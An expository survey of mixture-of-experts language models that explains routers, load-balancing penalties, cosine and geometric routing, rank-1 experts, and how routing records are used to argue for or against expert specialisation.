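# Semantic specialisation of experts in mixture-of-experts models, and geometric routing as a means of controlling them

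## Experts, routers and the meanings of specialisation

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model has layers that contain many small neural networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text through only a few of them. This design lets engineers add parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, without a matching rise in computation per word. Because different experts process different text, researchers have long asked whether an expert specialises in something a person could name, such as dates, legal prose or closing brackets. More recently, they have asked whether routers that choose experts by their position in a learned space would let people identify an expert's function and use that expert to change the model's output.

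### The transformer and its expert layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network works on each token separately. Both add their output to the token's running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

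$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}.$$

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities for the next token. Since every component only adds to the stream, a researcher can multiply one component's addition by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' scores it raises most.

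Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 35 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 35 equally likely tokens.

An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with $N$ experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$, each usually a feed-forward network itself. For a token vector $x$ the layer's output is

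$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of selected experts and $g_i(x)$ is the weight on expert $i$. The standard linear router holds one learned vector $w_i$ per expert. It scores the expert by the dot product $h_i(x) = w_i \cdot x$ and converts the scores with softmax:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j(x)}}.$$

The $k$ experts with the highest scores form $\mathcal{T}$, hence the name top-k selection.

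Suppose that a token has the vector $x = (2, 1)$ and that the layer has four experts, of which it selects two. (Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.) The router's vectors are $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$, $w_3 = (0.5, -1)$ and $w_4 = (-1, 1)$, so the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax gives 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, and experts 1 and 2 win. Rescaled to sum to one, their weights are 0.731 and 0.269. If expert 1 computes $(0, 2)$ from this token and expert 2 computes $(4, -1)$, the layer's output is

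$$y = 0.731 \times (0, 2) + 0.269 \times (4, -1) \approx (1.08,\ 1.19),$$

and the residual stream moves from $(2, 1)$ to about $(3.08,\ 2.19)$. Experts 3 and 4 never run.

Papers differ over the rescaling. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which brought sparse expert layers to large language models, applied softmax to the selected scores only, which gives the 0.731 and 0.269 above. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) kept the original weights, here 0.644 and 0.237, which would make the output about $(0.95,\ 1.05)$. The difference matters for its model because it selected a single expert per token. Softmax over one score always returns 1, so the rescaled weight would give the router no signal to learn from.

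The number of experts has grown. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that Mixtral selects two of eight experts, GPT-OSS-120B four of 128, Qwen3-235B eight of 128, and Kimi K2 eight of 384. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing.

### Why routers collapse, and what engineers do about it

The formulas above do nothing to spread tokens evenly across experts. An expert that the router skips gets no correction from that token in training, while a selected expert improves a little and so becomes a slightly better choice next time. Shazeer and colleagues called this imbalance "self-reinforcing" and measured it on a model with 256 experts. Without any balancing term, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load and test perplexity was 39.8. With balancing, the busiest expert carried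 between 1.07 and 1.47 times the average, and perplexity fell to about 35.6. Idle experts waste both parameters and hardware, because large models keep different experts on different chips and the other chips must wait for the busiest one.

Collapse is not inevitable, though. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) trained small Switch-style models with no balancing term and found the load only about 10% out of balance. It concluded that the routing was close to random, which is also a poor result.

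The usual remedy adds a penalty to the training objective. Fedus and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of a batch's tokens sent to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the router's average probability for expert $i$ over the batch, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty (0.01 in their models). With perfectly even routing, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals $1/N$, and the penalty is $\alpha$. If the layer selects one expert per token and every token in the batch is like the one in the example, then $f_1$ is 1, the other fractions are 0, and the penalty is $\alpha \times 4 \times 0.644$, or about $2.6\alpha$. Training cannot adjust $f_i$ directly, because token counts don't change smoothly. It adjusts $P_i$ instead, and the penalty pushes each $P_i$ down in proportion to $f_i$, so the busiest expert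 loses probability fastest.

The penalty can work against the model's main task, since a busy expert may still be well suited to a token. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) therefore drops the penalty and adds a bias to each expert's score before top-k selection. The bias rises when the expert has recently received too few tokens and falls when it has received too many.

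The amount of text over which the balancing penalty is computed affects how far experts can specialise. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, pointed out that common training software computes the penalty within each micro-batch, the handful of text sequences that one processor handles at a time. If those sequences are all computer code, the penalty pushes the code evenly across all experts, so none can specialise in it. They computed $f_i$ over the whole batch instead. Under micro-batch balancing, no expert took more than 15% of selections on code or mathematics, whereas under whole-batch balancing many experts passed 20% on mathematics. Perplexity on a model with 3.4 billion parameters improved from 8.167 to 8.038. A control run that counted tokens from a random sample of the whole batch, no bigger than a micro-batch, reached 8.041, so the gain came from the variety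 of the text rather than its quantity.

*Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) says the bias method gives experts the most freedom to specialise, but Qiu and colleagues found that this method also did much worse with micro-batch counts (8.521 against 8.080). If a model shows no experts for particular topics, a training rule may have prevented them from forming. An even load is not evidence of specialisation either, since, as Li observes, it helps the hardware but doesn't show whether the experts have divided up knowledge usefully.

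### What "specialised" can mean

Interpretability researchers call a unit of a network, such as a single neuron or a whole expert, monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic units are common. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. Whether an expert counts as monosemantic depends on what one accepts as a concept, and the literature uses that word for at least six different things.

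An expert may specialise by token, taking one particular word wherever it occurs, or by grammar. In a small model trained for *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), one first-layer expert groups the fairly rare words "both" and "each" with the very common "were" and "are". Semantic specialisation groups different words by meaning. Shazeer and colleagues listed the contexts that most strongly activated a few of the 2,048 experts in a translation model. The list for expert 2004 includes "rapidly", "swiftly", "fastest" and "quick", but also "static" and "volatile", so the theme is loose.

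A topic domain is broader than a meaning. According to Herbst and colleagues, one expert in OLMoE, a small open model, is active mostly in legal and patent documents and promotes words such as "patents" and "inventor". An expert specialised by language might take Japanese text on any subject, and *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* is about this kind of specialisation. An expert may also specialise in an operation. Another OLMoE expert becomes active inside formatting commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and promotes the closing bracket. It is specialised by operation but not by subject, since people use LaTeX to write about everything from algebra to economics.

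These senses of specialisation overlap in practice. Shazeer and colleagues describe expert 752 as handling the word "a" where it introduces the object of a verb phrase about importance or leadership. All ten contexts they list for it centre on "a", in phrases like "plays a central" and "assume a leadership". The description combines a token, a grammatical role and a meaning, and ten contexts are too few to tell which of these the router responds to.

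So a negative result for one sense of specialisation leaves the others open. Mixtral's developers reported little specialisation by domain, which does not rule out specialisation by token. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) recounts that the analysis of OLMoE measured domain and vocabulary specialisation separately. The unit of routing also matters. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which routers that chose experts token by token tended to produce shallow grammatical specialists, while routers that chose once for a whole sequence produced topic experts.

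### Three claims that need different evidence

A researcher who reports a "time expert" could mean that the router sends words about time to this expert, that the expert makes the model more likely to produce words about time, or that one can identify it as the expert for time from the router's parameters.

To test the claim about incoming tokens, researchers can run text through the model, record which tokens are routed to each expert, and compare the results with what chance or word frequency would produce. Testing the claim about output requires them to block or alter the expert, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and check whether words about time become less likely while the probabilities of other words stay the same. They must also compare the results with those from a randomly chosen expert, since any damage to a network has some effect.

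The routing record doesn't establish the claim about output, for several reasons. The simplest, given by Herbst and colleagues, is that a selected expert may contribute very little. If expert 1 in the worked example had computed $(0,\ 0.02)$ instead of $(0,\ 2)$, the routing record would be identical, but the expert would have contributed almost nothing. They therefore rank tokens by the size of the expert's weighted output, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, rather than by the router's weight alone.

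An expert that does act may write information on a different subject from what it reads. For example, Ternovtsii and Bilak found experts that read verb stems and write suffixes such as "-ing". Even an expert that both reads and writes information about time may be redundant. Removing it would change little if attention or a neighbouring expert supplied the same information.

Tokens arriving at the same expert may also be weak evidence of learning. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), by the same two researchers, reports a model whose experts had fixed random positions in routing space. It reached a perplexity of 35.03 in a single training run, against 33.93 for their best learned version. Tokens with similar vectors would tend to land on the same experts in such a model too, because similar vectors get similar scores. Its routing record could therefore look semantic even though the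 expert positions were never trained.

A router may select an expert even when another would do better. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) held four trained models fixed and compared the router's choices with other sets of experts that used the same amount of computation. The router chose well on tokens that the model predicted confidently, but it missed better sets of experts on the uncertain tokens that decide hard reasoning problems.

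Ternovtsii and Bilak accept the distinction and call their own evidence from routing and labels "correlational" before they turn to interventions. Attribution, the method Herbst and colleagues use, falls between correlational evidence and intervention. It calculates how much an expert's addition to the residual stream directly raises the score of a given word. This is better than a routing record because it measures the expert's output. But attribution doesn't remove the expert, so it cannot show how later layers would compensate for the loss.

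The separate claim about geometry concerns cosine routing, in which the router compares only the directions of the token's vector and the expert's learned position, ignoring their lengths. Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that this makes an expert's function readable from its position, without running any text through the model. Testing this requires naming experts' functions from their positions alone and then checking the names against interventions. Successful steering is not enough, because their paper reports that experts under a linear router can be steered too. Good labels are also not enough if they come from the expert's output weights, as most of the paper's labels do, because those weights can be read with any kind of router.

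## Cosine routing: choosing experts by position

Cosine routing was introduced to language models to fix a training problem, not to make experts interpretable. In *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022) argued that linear routers damage the token vectors they sort. When training adjusts a token's vector, part of the adjustment comes through the router, and that part is always a weighted sum of the experts' vectors. Their model had 32 experts and 768-dimensional token vectors, so the router could pull tokens along at most 32 of the 768 dimensions. It also tended to pull tokens that shared an expert closer together. They called this representation collapse, which is a different problem from overloading a few experts.

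The derivation shows that the vector is pulled, but not that it collapses, because the rest of the training signal can move it in any direction. Measurements gave the derivation some support. In the model with a linear router, the spread of token vectors within groups shrank relative to the spread between groups during training, although it stayed well above zero.

Their remedy, X-MoE, routes tokens in a separate, smaller space. A learned matrix projects each token's vector from 768 numbers down to 16, and each expert has a learned vector of 16 numbers. The router scales both vectors to the same length, which places them on the surface of a sphere in 16 dimensions (a hypersphere), and picks the expert closest to the token. X-MoE averaged 65.3 on seven multilingual benchmarks, against 63.8 for the same model with a linear router.

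The projection and the rescaling seem to help only when used together. On XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, the full method scored 72.2. It scored 71.5 without the projection, 71.4 without the rescaling and 71.6 without either, so comparing angles alone did not improve quality.

### What the cosine score leaves out

Write $x$ for the token's vector, $W$ for the projection and $c_i$ for the centroid of expert $i$. The cosine score is

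$$s_i(x) = \cos\theta_i = \frac{(Wx)\cdot c_i}{\lVert Wx\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors and the double bars denote length. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. A linear router's dot product contains the same cosine, multiplied by both lengths:

$$w_i\cdot x = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta_i.$$

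Suppose a token has length 1 and there are two experts. Expert A's vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the token, while expert B's has length 2 and a cosine of 0.5. The dot products are 0.9 and 1.0, so a linear router picks B, whereas a cosine router picks A, whose direction matches the token's far better. Chi and colleagues justified the rescaling by arguing that, under a dot product, some experts receive more tokens merely because their vectors are longer.

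The token's own length scales every expert's score by the same factor, so it cannot change their order, but in a linear router it does change how much weight the top expert gets. If the token in the example had length 10, the dot products would be 9 and 10, and softmax would give B a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.52. In a cosine router, the token's length has no effect on the weights.

Every cosine router selects the same experts as some linear router would. Dividing by $\lVert Wx\rVert$ leaves the order of the experts unchanged, so if the centroids have length 1, the order depends only on $(W^\top c_i)\cdot x$, which is a dot product with a fixed vector. Unlike a linear router, however, a cosine router cannot favour an expert by lengthening its vector. This bears on the claim that geometry makes experts readable, since a researcher can measure angles to a linear router's vectors too. Those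 angles alone don't determine which experts are chosen, because the vectors' lengths also matter.

### Temperature

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so softmax turns them into nearly even weights. With 32 experts, softmax would give an expert a probability of only 0.19 even if the token were perfectly aligned with that expert and directly opposed to the other 31. Cosine routers therefore rescale the scores by a temperature, $\tau$, before softmax.

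X-MoE divides by the temperature. Ternovtsii and Bilak's models multiply by it, so in their work a higher temperature means sharper routing, the reverse of the usual convention. With multiplication, the ratio between two experts' weights is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{\tau(\cos\theta_i - \cos\theta_j)}.$$

For two experts with cosines of 0.6 and 0.5, a temperature of 30 gives a weight ratio of $e^3$, or about 20, and a temperature of 10 gives $e^1$, or about 2.7. At 30, nearly all the weight goes to the closer expert, while at 10 the router blends the two. The router selects the same experts in both cases, because temperature doesn't change the order of the scores.

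Quality seems to depend little on the exact temperature. When Ternovtsii and Bilak lowered one model's temperature from 30 to 15, perplexity rose from 33.93 to 34.06, a smaller change than they saw between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

### SRA: full-sized experts with anchors

Ternovtsii and Bilak's *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* uses the cosine score for a new purpose, interpretability. Its model, the Semantic Resonance Architecture (SRA), has four layers with 256 experts each, and every expert is an ordinary two-layer feed-forward network. Each expert has a centroid, which the paper calls an "anchor".

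SRA compares tokens and anchors at the model's full width of 512 numbers, without a projection. For each token, the router computes the cosine with all 256 anchors, multiplies by the temperature and applies softmax to all 256 results. It then keeps the highest few (four in the main models), rescales their weights to sum to one, and adds up the weighted outputs of those experts. The temperature is learned, and it settled near 9.7 whether it started at 5, 10 or 20.

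The 256 anchors start out mutually perpendicular, which is possible because the space has 512 dimensions. They stayed well apart during training, with an average cosine of 0.037 between two anchors in the first layer of one trained model.

The paper says that applying softmax to all the experts before selection lets the training signal reach every anchor, even when the router selects a single expert. In the printed formulas, however, rescaling the selected weights cancels the contribution of the unselected experts, so with a single expert the language-modelling objective cannot move the anchors. Fedus and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the original weights. Only the balancing penalty, which pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, can move the anchors, because it depends on the probabilities before selection (SRA uses a variant called the bandpass loss). This affects how to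 interpret the anchors, because some of the training runs began by selecting one expert per token. On the formulas as printed, only the balancing penalty shaped the anchors directly in that phase.

An SRA router has exactly as many parameters as a linear one, 256 × 512 or 131,072 per layer, and needs about three times the arithmetic. The two reached similar perplexity. With anchors, a researcher can compute the cosine between a token and any anchor and see why the router chose one expert over another. According to the paper, this explains only the routing, and the computation inside an expert, a feed-forward network with hundreds of neurons, remains opaque.

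### ST-MoE: experts with a single neuron

Ternovtsii and Bilak dealt with that opacity by shrinking the expert. Their Semantic Trajectory MoE (ST-MoE), which is unrelated to a Google model of the same name from 2022, has eight layers of 1,024 experts, and each expert is a single neuron. It holds a read vector $d_i$ and a write vector $u_i$, both of 1,024 numbers, the width of this model. For an incoming vector $h$ it computes

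$$E_i(h) = \mathrm{SiLU}(d_i\cdot h)\;u_i, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The dot product measures how far $h$ points along the read vector. SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The result sets how much of the write vector the expert adds to the stream.

For the same token $(2, 1)$, an expert with the read vector $(1, 0)$ and the write vector $(0, 2)$ computes a dot product of 2. SiLU turns this into 1.76, so the output is $(0,\ 3.52)$. If the read vector were $(-1, 0)$, the dot product would be −2 and the output about $(0,\ -0.48)$, which is smaller and in the opposite direction. The expert's output is always a multiple of $(0, 2)$. Mathematicians call such a map rank-1, hence the name rank-1 expert.

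Excluding bias terms, each of these experts has 2,048 parameters, whereas an expert in the largest SRA model has about 524,000. The smaller experts are less powerful, but a researcher can see everything one of them can output by examining a single vector.

Ternovtsii and Bilak call rank-1 experts "monosemantic by construction". The construction guarantees that each expert has a single direction, but that direction may not represent a single concept. One direction can raise the scores of several unrelated words at once, and under superposition we would expect some directions to do this. Each expert therefore has to be examined to determine whether it is monosemantic.

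They also checked whether the experts copy what they read. Across all 8,192 experts, the cosine between read and write vectors averaged 0.157. None exceeded 0.8 in absolute value, and 62.3% were below 0.2. They conclude that experts read one concept and write a different, perpendicular one. The figures rule out copying, but they fit the claim that the concepts are perpendicular less well. Two random vectors of 1,024 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, and almost none reach 0.2. More than a third of the experts did, so many of them write something measurably related to what they read.

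### The forward pass, wide and deep

Routing in ST-MoE takes place in 64 dimensions. Each expert has a centroid of 64 numbers, scaled to length 1, and the temperature is fixed at 30. The layer can also route the same token several times. It processes a token as follows:

1. Project the token's vector to 64 numbers and scale the result to length 1. This is the token's position.
2. Compute the cosine between the position and all 1,024 centroids, multiply by 30 and apply softmax. Keep the top $k$ experts and rescale their weights to sum to one.
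3. Run those experts on the token's current state, which is its original vector plus any updates so far in this layer. Add the weighted sum of their outputs to the running update.
4. If passes remain, compute a new position from the updated state and return to step 2. Otherwise, add the running update to the residual stream.

All passes draw on the same experts and the same projection. In symbols, with $a$ for the running update, each pass computes

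$$a \leftarrow a + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} w_i\,\mathrm{SiLU}\big(d_i\cdot(x+a)\big)\,u_i,$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of selected experts and $w_i$ is now the rescaled weight on expert $i$.

The Wide version makes one pass with 12 experts, and the Deep version makes three passes with four experts each. Both run 12 experts per token in every layer, so they use about the same amount of computation. But in Deep, an expert in the second pass can respond to the first pass's output, which would in principle let simple experts combine into more complicated functions. An earlier design could not do this because its experts were fixed vectors with no read step, so the layer only added up the vectors a token met, whatever path the token took.

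The fully trained Deep model mostly applied the same four experts in all three passes, which amplified their output but did little to combine functions. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that the sets of experts chosen in different passes overlapped by 97%, and that the updates from the first two passes had a cosine similarity of 0.805. Deep's final perplexity was within one point of Wide's.

Repeated routing did help, since forcing all three passes to use the token's first position raised perplexity from 34.62 to 37.26. The paper attributes this to the few experts that do change between passes. But fixing the position also fixes the weights $w_i$, so the test doesn't separate the effect of changing experts from the effect of changing weights.

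The two versions pose different problems for a researcher trying to locate an expert's function. In Wide, 12 experts act on a token at once and their outputs mix. In Deep, fewer experts act on the token, but each acts repeatedly on a state it has already altered.

### What a centroid can reveal

Ternovtsii and Bilak say that an expert's centroid reveals its function, and that a token's distance from the centroid indicates how strongly the token will activate the expert. They can also steer the model by pushing a token's position towards a chosen centroid, because tokens and centroids share the same space.

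The equations support only a weaker claim, that an expert's centroid describes which tokens it will receive. A rank-1 expert has three separate learned vectors. The centroid determines whether the layer selects the expert, the read vector determines how strongly it acts, and the write vector determines what it contributes. Nothing in the forward pass requires these vectors to be related. A token could be close to a centroid and still have a dot product of zero with the read vector, so the layer would select the expert but the expert would add nothing. Any link between an expert's position and its output has to come from training and must be measured.

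The 64-dimensional space can also hold at most 64 mutually perpendicular vectors, so the 1,024 centroids cannot all be perpendicular to one another, whereas SRA's 256 anchors in 512 dimensions can be. Ternovtsii and Bilak defend the bottleneck because routing in the full 768 dimensions made perplexity 3.1% worse in a smaller model.

### Counting the routing parameters

The bottleneck saves parameters. A linear router for ST-MoE would need one vector of 1,024 numbers for each of 1,024 experts in each of eight layers, or 8.39 million parameters. Ternovtsii and Bilak report that their cosine router uses 1.57 million, which they describe as a saving of 80%.

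Their total appears to include parameters the router doesn't use. The projection takes 1,024 × 64 parameters per layer and the centroids take the same number, which makes 1.05 million over eight layers. They report the same figure for a version that selects one expert per token. The remaining half million in their total matches the size of an optional set of vectors for moving a token's position between passes, which they found did not help. Counting only the 1.05 million, the saving is closer to 87%.

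The reduction in parameters comes from the projection rather than the cosine score, since SRA's cosine router is no smaller than a linear one. A linear router that first projected tokens to 64 dimensions would reduce them just as much. Any comparison between ST-MoE and a full linear router therefore changes both the score and the number of router parameters.

### The theory of perturbed cosine routers

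Ignoring length may increase the amount of data needed to recover a model's parameters. Nguyen, Akbarian and colleagues (2024) studied this data requirement for cosine-routed models in *Statistical Advantages of Perturbing Cosine Router in Mixture of Experts*. They assumed that the data came from a cosine-routed mixture of experts, with random noise added, and analysed fitting a model of the same form by least squares.

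As the number of examples $n$ grows, the fitted model's predictions approach the true ones quickly, with an error of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, but its parameters may converge much more slowly. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the error in at least one kind of parameter shrinks more slowly than any fixed positive power of $1/n$, and possibly only as a power of $1/\log n$. If an error shrinks like $1/\log n$, halving it requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion.

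The trouble comes from the missing length. Stretching an expert's vector leaves every score unchanged, or in symbols

$$c_i \cdot \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial c_i} = 0.$$

The vector's length therefore cannot be determined from the data, and in the proof this interferes with estimating the parameters. However, the theorem does not identify which parameter is slow to learn. It could be the length itself, and failing to learn that would do no harm because no score depends on it. Nguyen and colleagues infer that, in the worst case, the experts themselves might be equally slow to learn.

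Their remedy adds small positive constants $a$ and $b$ to the two lengths:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{c_i\cdot x}{(\lVert c_i\rVert + a)(\lVert x\rVert + b)}.$$

They call this adding noise, though the constants are fixed. Vector length now matters slightly. With $a = 0.1$, a vector of length 1 keeps 91% of its cosine and one of length 2 keeps 95%, so expert A in the earlier example would still score well above expert B. The change improves the slowest rate to roughly $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times the data.

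The improvement holds only for experts that are "strongly identifiable", meaning roughly that no combination of small changes to the other parameters can reproduce the effect of a small change to one. This includes single neurons with common nonlinear functions such as ReLU or tanh, but not purely linear experts. With ReLU experts, the perturbed router only matches the known worst-case rate for an ordinary linear router.

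In a simulation with eight ReLU experts, the combined parameter error fell with sample size $n$ as $n^{-0.5}$ for the perturbed router and as $n^{-0.11}$ for the plain one. Halving the error therefore takes four times the data with the perturbed router and more than 500 times with the plain one. The effect on language models was much smaller. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 38.02 to 37.86.

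The proofs rest on assumptions that language models do not meet. The most demanding is that the data come from a mixture of experts with the router under study, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge is often false in practice. The proofs also assume independent examples, bounded inputs and parameters, and experts that all differ from one another. The slow rates do not carry over directly to X-MoE, because the analysis lets the length of each expert's vector vary, whereas X-MoE holds it constant throughout training. In this theory, "specialisation" means recovering the true experts' parameters, whether or not their functions would make sense to a person.

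Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that their temperature of 30 may play a role analogous to the perturbation. The algebra doesn't support this, because a cosine multiplied by 30 still doesn't depend on length, so the equation that causes the difficulty still holds.

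## Records of which tokens go to which experts

Whatever score a router uses, researchers can record which experts it selects for each token, and with what weights, without altering the model. These records can test only the claim about incoming tokens, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from them even on that claim.

### The disagreement of 2024

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) compared how Mixtral's router spread tokens from several subsets of the Pile, a large text collection sorted by source, over the eight experts in a layer. At every layer, the spread was very similar for ArXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of mathematics exercises differed, and only slightly. The paper did report some syntactic behaviour, illustrated with text samples coloured by expert, and found that neighbouring tokens often shared an expert. In one layer, consecutive tokens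 in the mathematics set had the same first-choice expert 28.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) treated the syntactic finding as a hint that nobody had yet studied systematically across models.

*OpenMoE* (2024) examined a model with 32 experts per layer and sorted tokens by training source, programming language, natural language, type of task, position in the text, and the identity of the token itself. Tokens from different sources and programming languages spread almost evenly over the experts. Routing differed more clearly between natural languages. Simplified and traditional Chinese tokens both went disproportionately to experts 5 and 16, for example, while Japanese and Korean tokens went disproportionately to expert 14. The strongest pattern was by token identity, which the paper called context-independent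 specialisation. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it ended, and "have", "has" and "had" were all among the top tokens for expert 30.

The token lists also suggest that Expert 21 received much of the code and mathematics because it handled tokens common in both, such as the equals sign and the line break, rather than because it specialised in those domains. The language preferences may have a similar cause, because OpenMoE's vocabulary usually has different tokens for different languages.

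Papers on two other 2024 models, DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE, reported more specialisation. DeepSeekMoE divides each layer into many small experts, which improved specialisation according to *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. OLMoE's developers measured specialisation by domain and by vocabulary, and how often pairs of experts worked on the same token. In the debate over whether experts specialise by domain or by token, Herbst and colleagues place both models on the domain side, and Mixtral and OpenMoE on the token side.

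The OpenMoE researchers looked for their token pattern in other models and found it in DeepSeekMoE but not in Mixtral. Based on a blog post, they guessed that Mixtral was probably built from a trained dense model, so that its experts started out nearly identical and already sensitive to context.

Routing also varies with depth in the network, though *OpenMoE* found no significant differences between layers and so shows routing from the third expert layer by default. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) did find differences. It measured Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. When a model continued the same opening with different tokens, the expert sets for those tokens had a similarity of about 0.09 in the first layer and 0.223, or 14 times the random level, in layer 14. Token identity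 therefore dominated routing at the start of the network, while the shared context had a clear influence in the middle.

Like Mixtral, at least one newer model shows little sign that experts specialise by topic. For each expert and each subset of the Pile, *RouterInterp* (2026) divided the subset's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. The ratios varied little around 1, whereas if each subset had its own dedicated experts, most would be close to 0 and a few would be very high. The paper adds that the router might use domains that cut across the Pile's subsets, which this test would miss.

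### How one record can support opposite conclusions

Much depends on the method, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer has eight experts and sends each token to one of them. Half the text is about law and half about biology. In both halves, 70% of the tokens are common words such as "the", which the router divides equally between experts 1 and 2. It divides the remaining legal tokens equally among experts 3, 4 and 5, and the remaining biological tokens equally among experts 6, 7 and 8.

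Six of the eight experts receive tokens from only one domain, but comparing expert usage between domains can obscure this. Experts 1 and 2 are the two busiest in both domains, so comparing the top two gives a Jaccard similarity of 1, and a researcher may conclude that the experts don't specialise. Comparing the full lists of usage figures gives a cosine similarity of 0.89, which also suggests heavy sharing. The specialisation becomes visible when the researcher checks where each expert's tokens come from.

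Whether the records show specialisation depends as much on the labels as on the metric. If the researcher sorts the same text into books and web pages, each an even mixture of law and biology, every expert receives equal amounts of text from books and web pages, and the records no longer show the specialisation. The same happens if the layer has fewer, larger experts. Merging expert 3 with 6, 4 with 7 and 5 with 8 leaves five experts, none of which receives more of one domain than the other.

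Mixtral has eight experts per layer and OLMoE has 64, so a single Mixtral expert could handle several kinds of token that OLMoE sends to separate experts. But the two models also differ in training data and method, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of expert size.

### Standing committees

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, compared the experts used most in different domains and were sceptical that experts specialise by domain. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights and took the top $k$ experts, where $k$ is the number the model selects per token. Between domains, these sets had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, that means two domains typically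 shared seven or eight of their top eight experts. Two random sets of eight from 64 experts would share one on average.

They then looked for experts that ranked in the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains and kept those with the best combination of high and steady rank. This left between one and five experts per layer, which they call a standing committee. Words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" went repeatedly to committee members in several domains, while technical terms were spread across many other experts. So even by their own account, domain knowledge may lie outside the committee.

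Wang and colleagues record routing only at the last token of each question unless they state otherwise, which weakens their main result. If the prompts all end with the same words, as multiple-choice prompts often do, that token is identical in every domain. Given the token pattern reported in *OpenMoE*, we would then expect high overlap between domains even in a model with many experts that specialise by domain.

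Their concentration figures are consistent with this problem. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all experts receive equal weight to nearly 1 when one expert receives all of it. If $k$ of $N$ experts share all the weight equally, the coefficient is $1 - k/N$.

| Model | Experts selected | $1 - k/N$ | Gini coefficient in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
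| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The averages over thousands of questions are thus about as concentrated as the routing of a single token. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few experts dominate more when the pool of experts is larger, since Qwen has the highest coefficient, but $1 - k/N$ alone gives the same ranking of the models.

Expert use is usually much more even when averaged over varied text than it is for a single token. In their rank-1 model, Ternovtsii and Bilak measured Gini coefficients for average use of 0.56 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last. Each token uses at most 12 of the 1,024 experts, so the coefficient for a single token is at least 0.988.

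*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It studied the base version of the same Qwen model and counted selections over all the content tokens in translated talks and other parallel text. In most layers the usage entropy, a measure of how evenly tokens spread across experts, was between 5.0 and 5.5 bits, equivalent to equal use of 32 to 45 experts. The Gini coefficient of 0.947 is equivalent to equal use of about seven. The two studies also used different text, and one counted selections while the other averaged weights, so the choice of token may not explain the whole gap.

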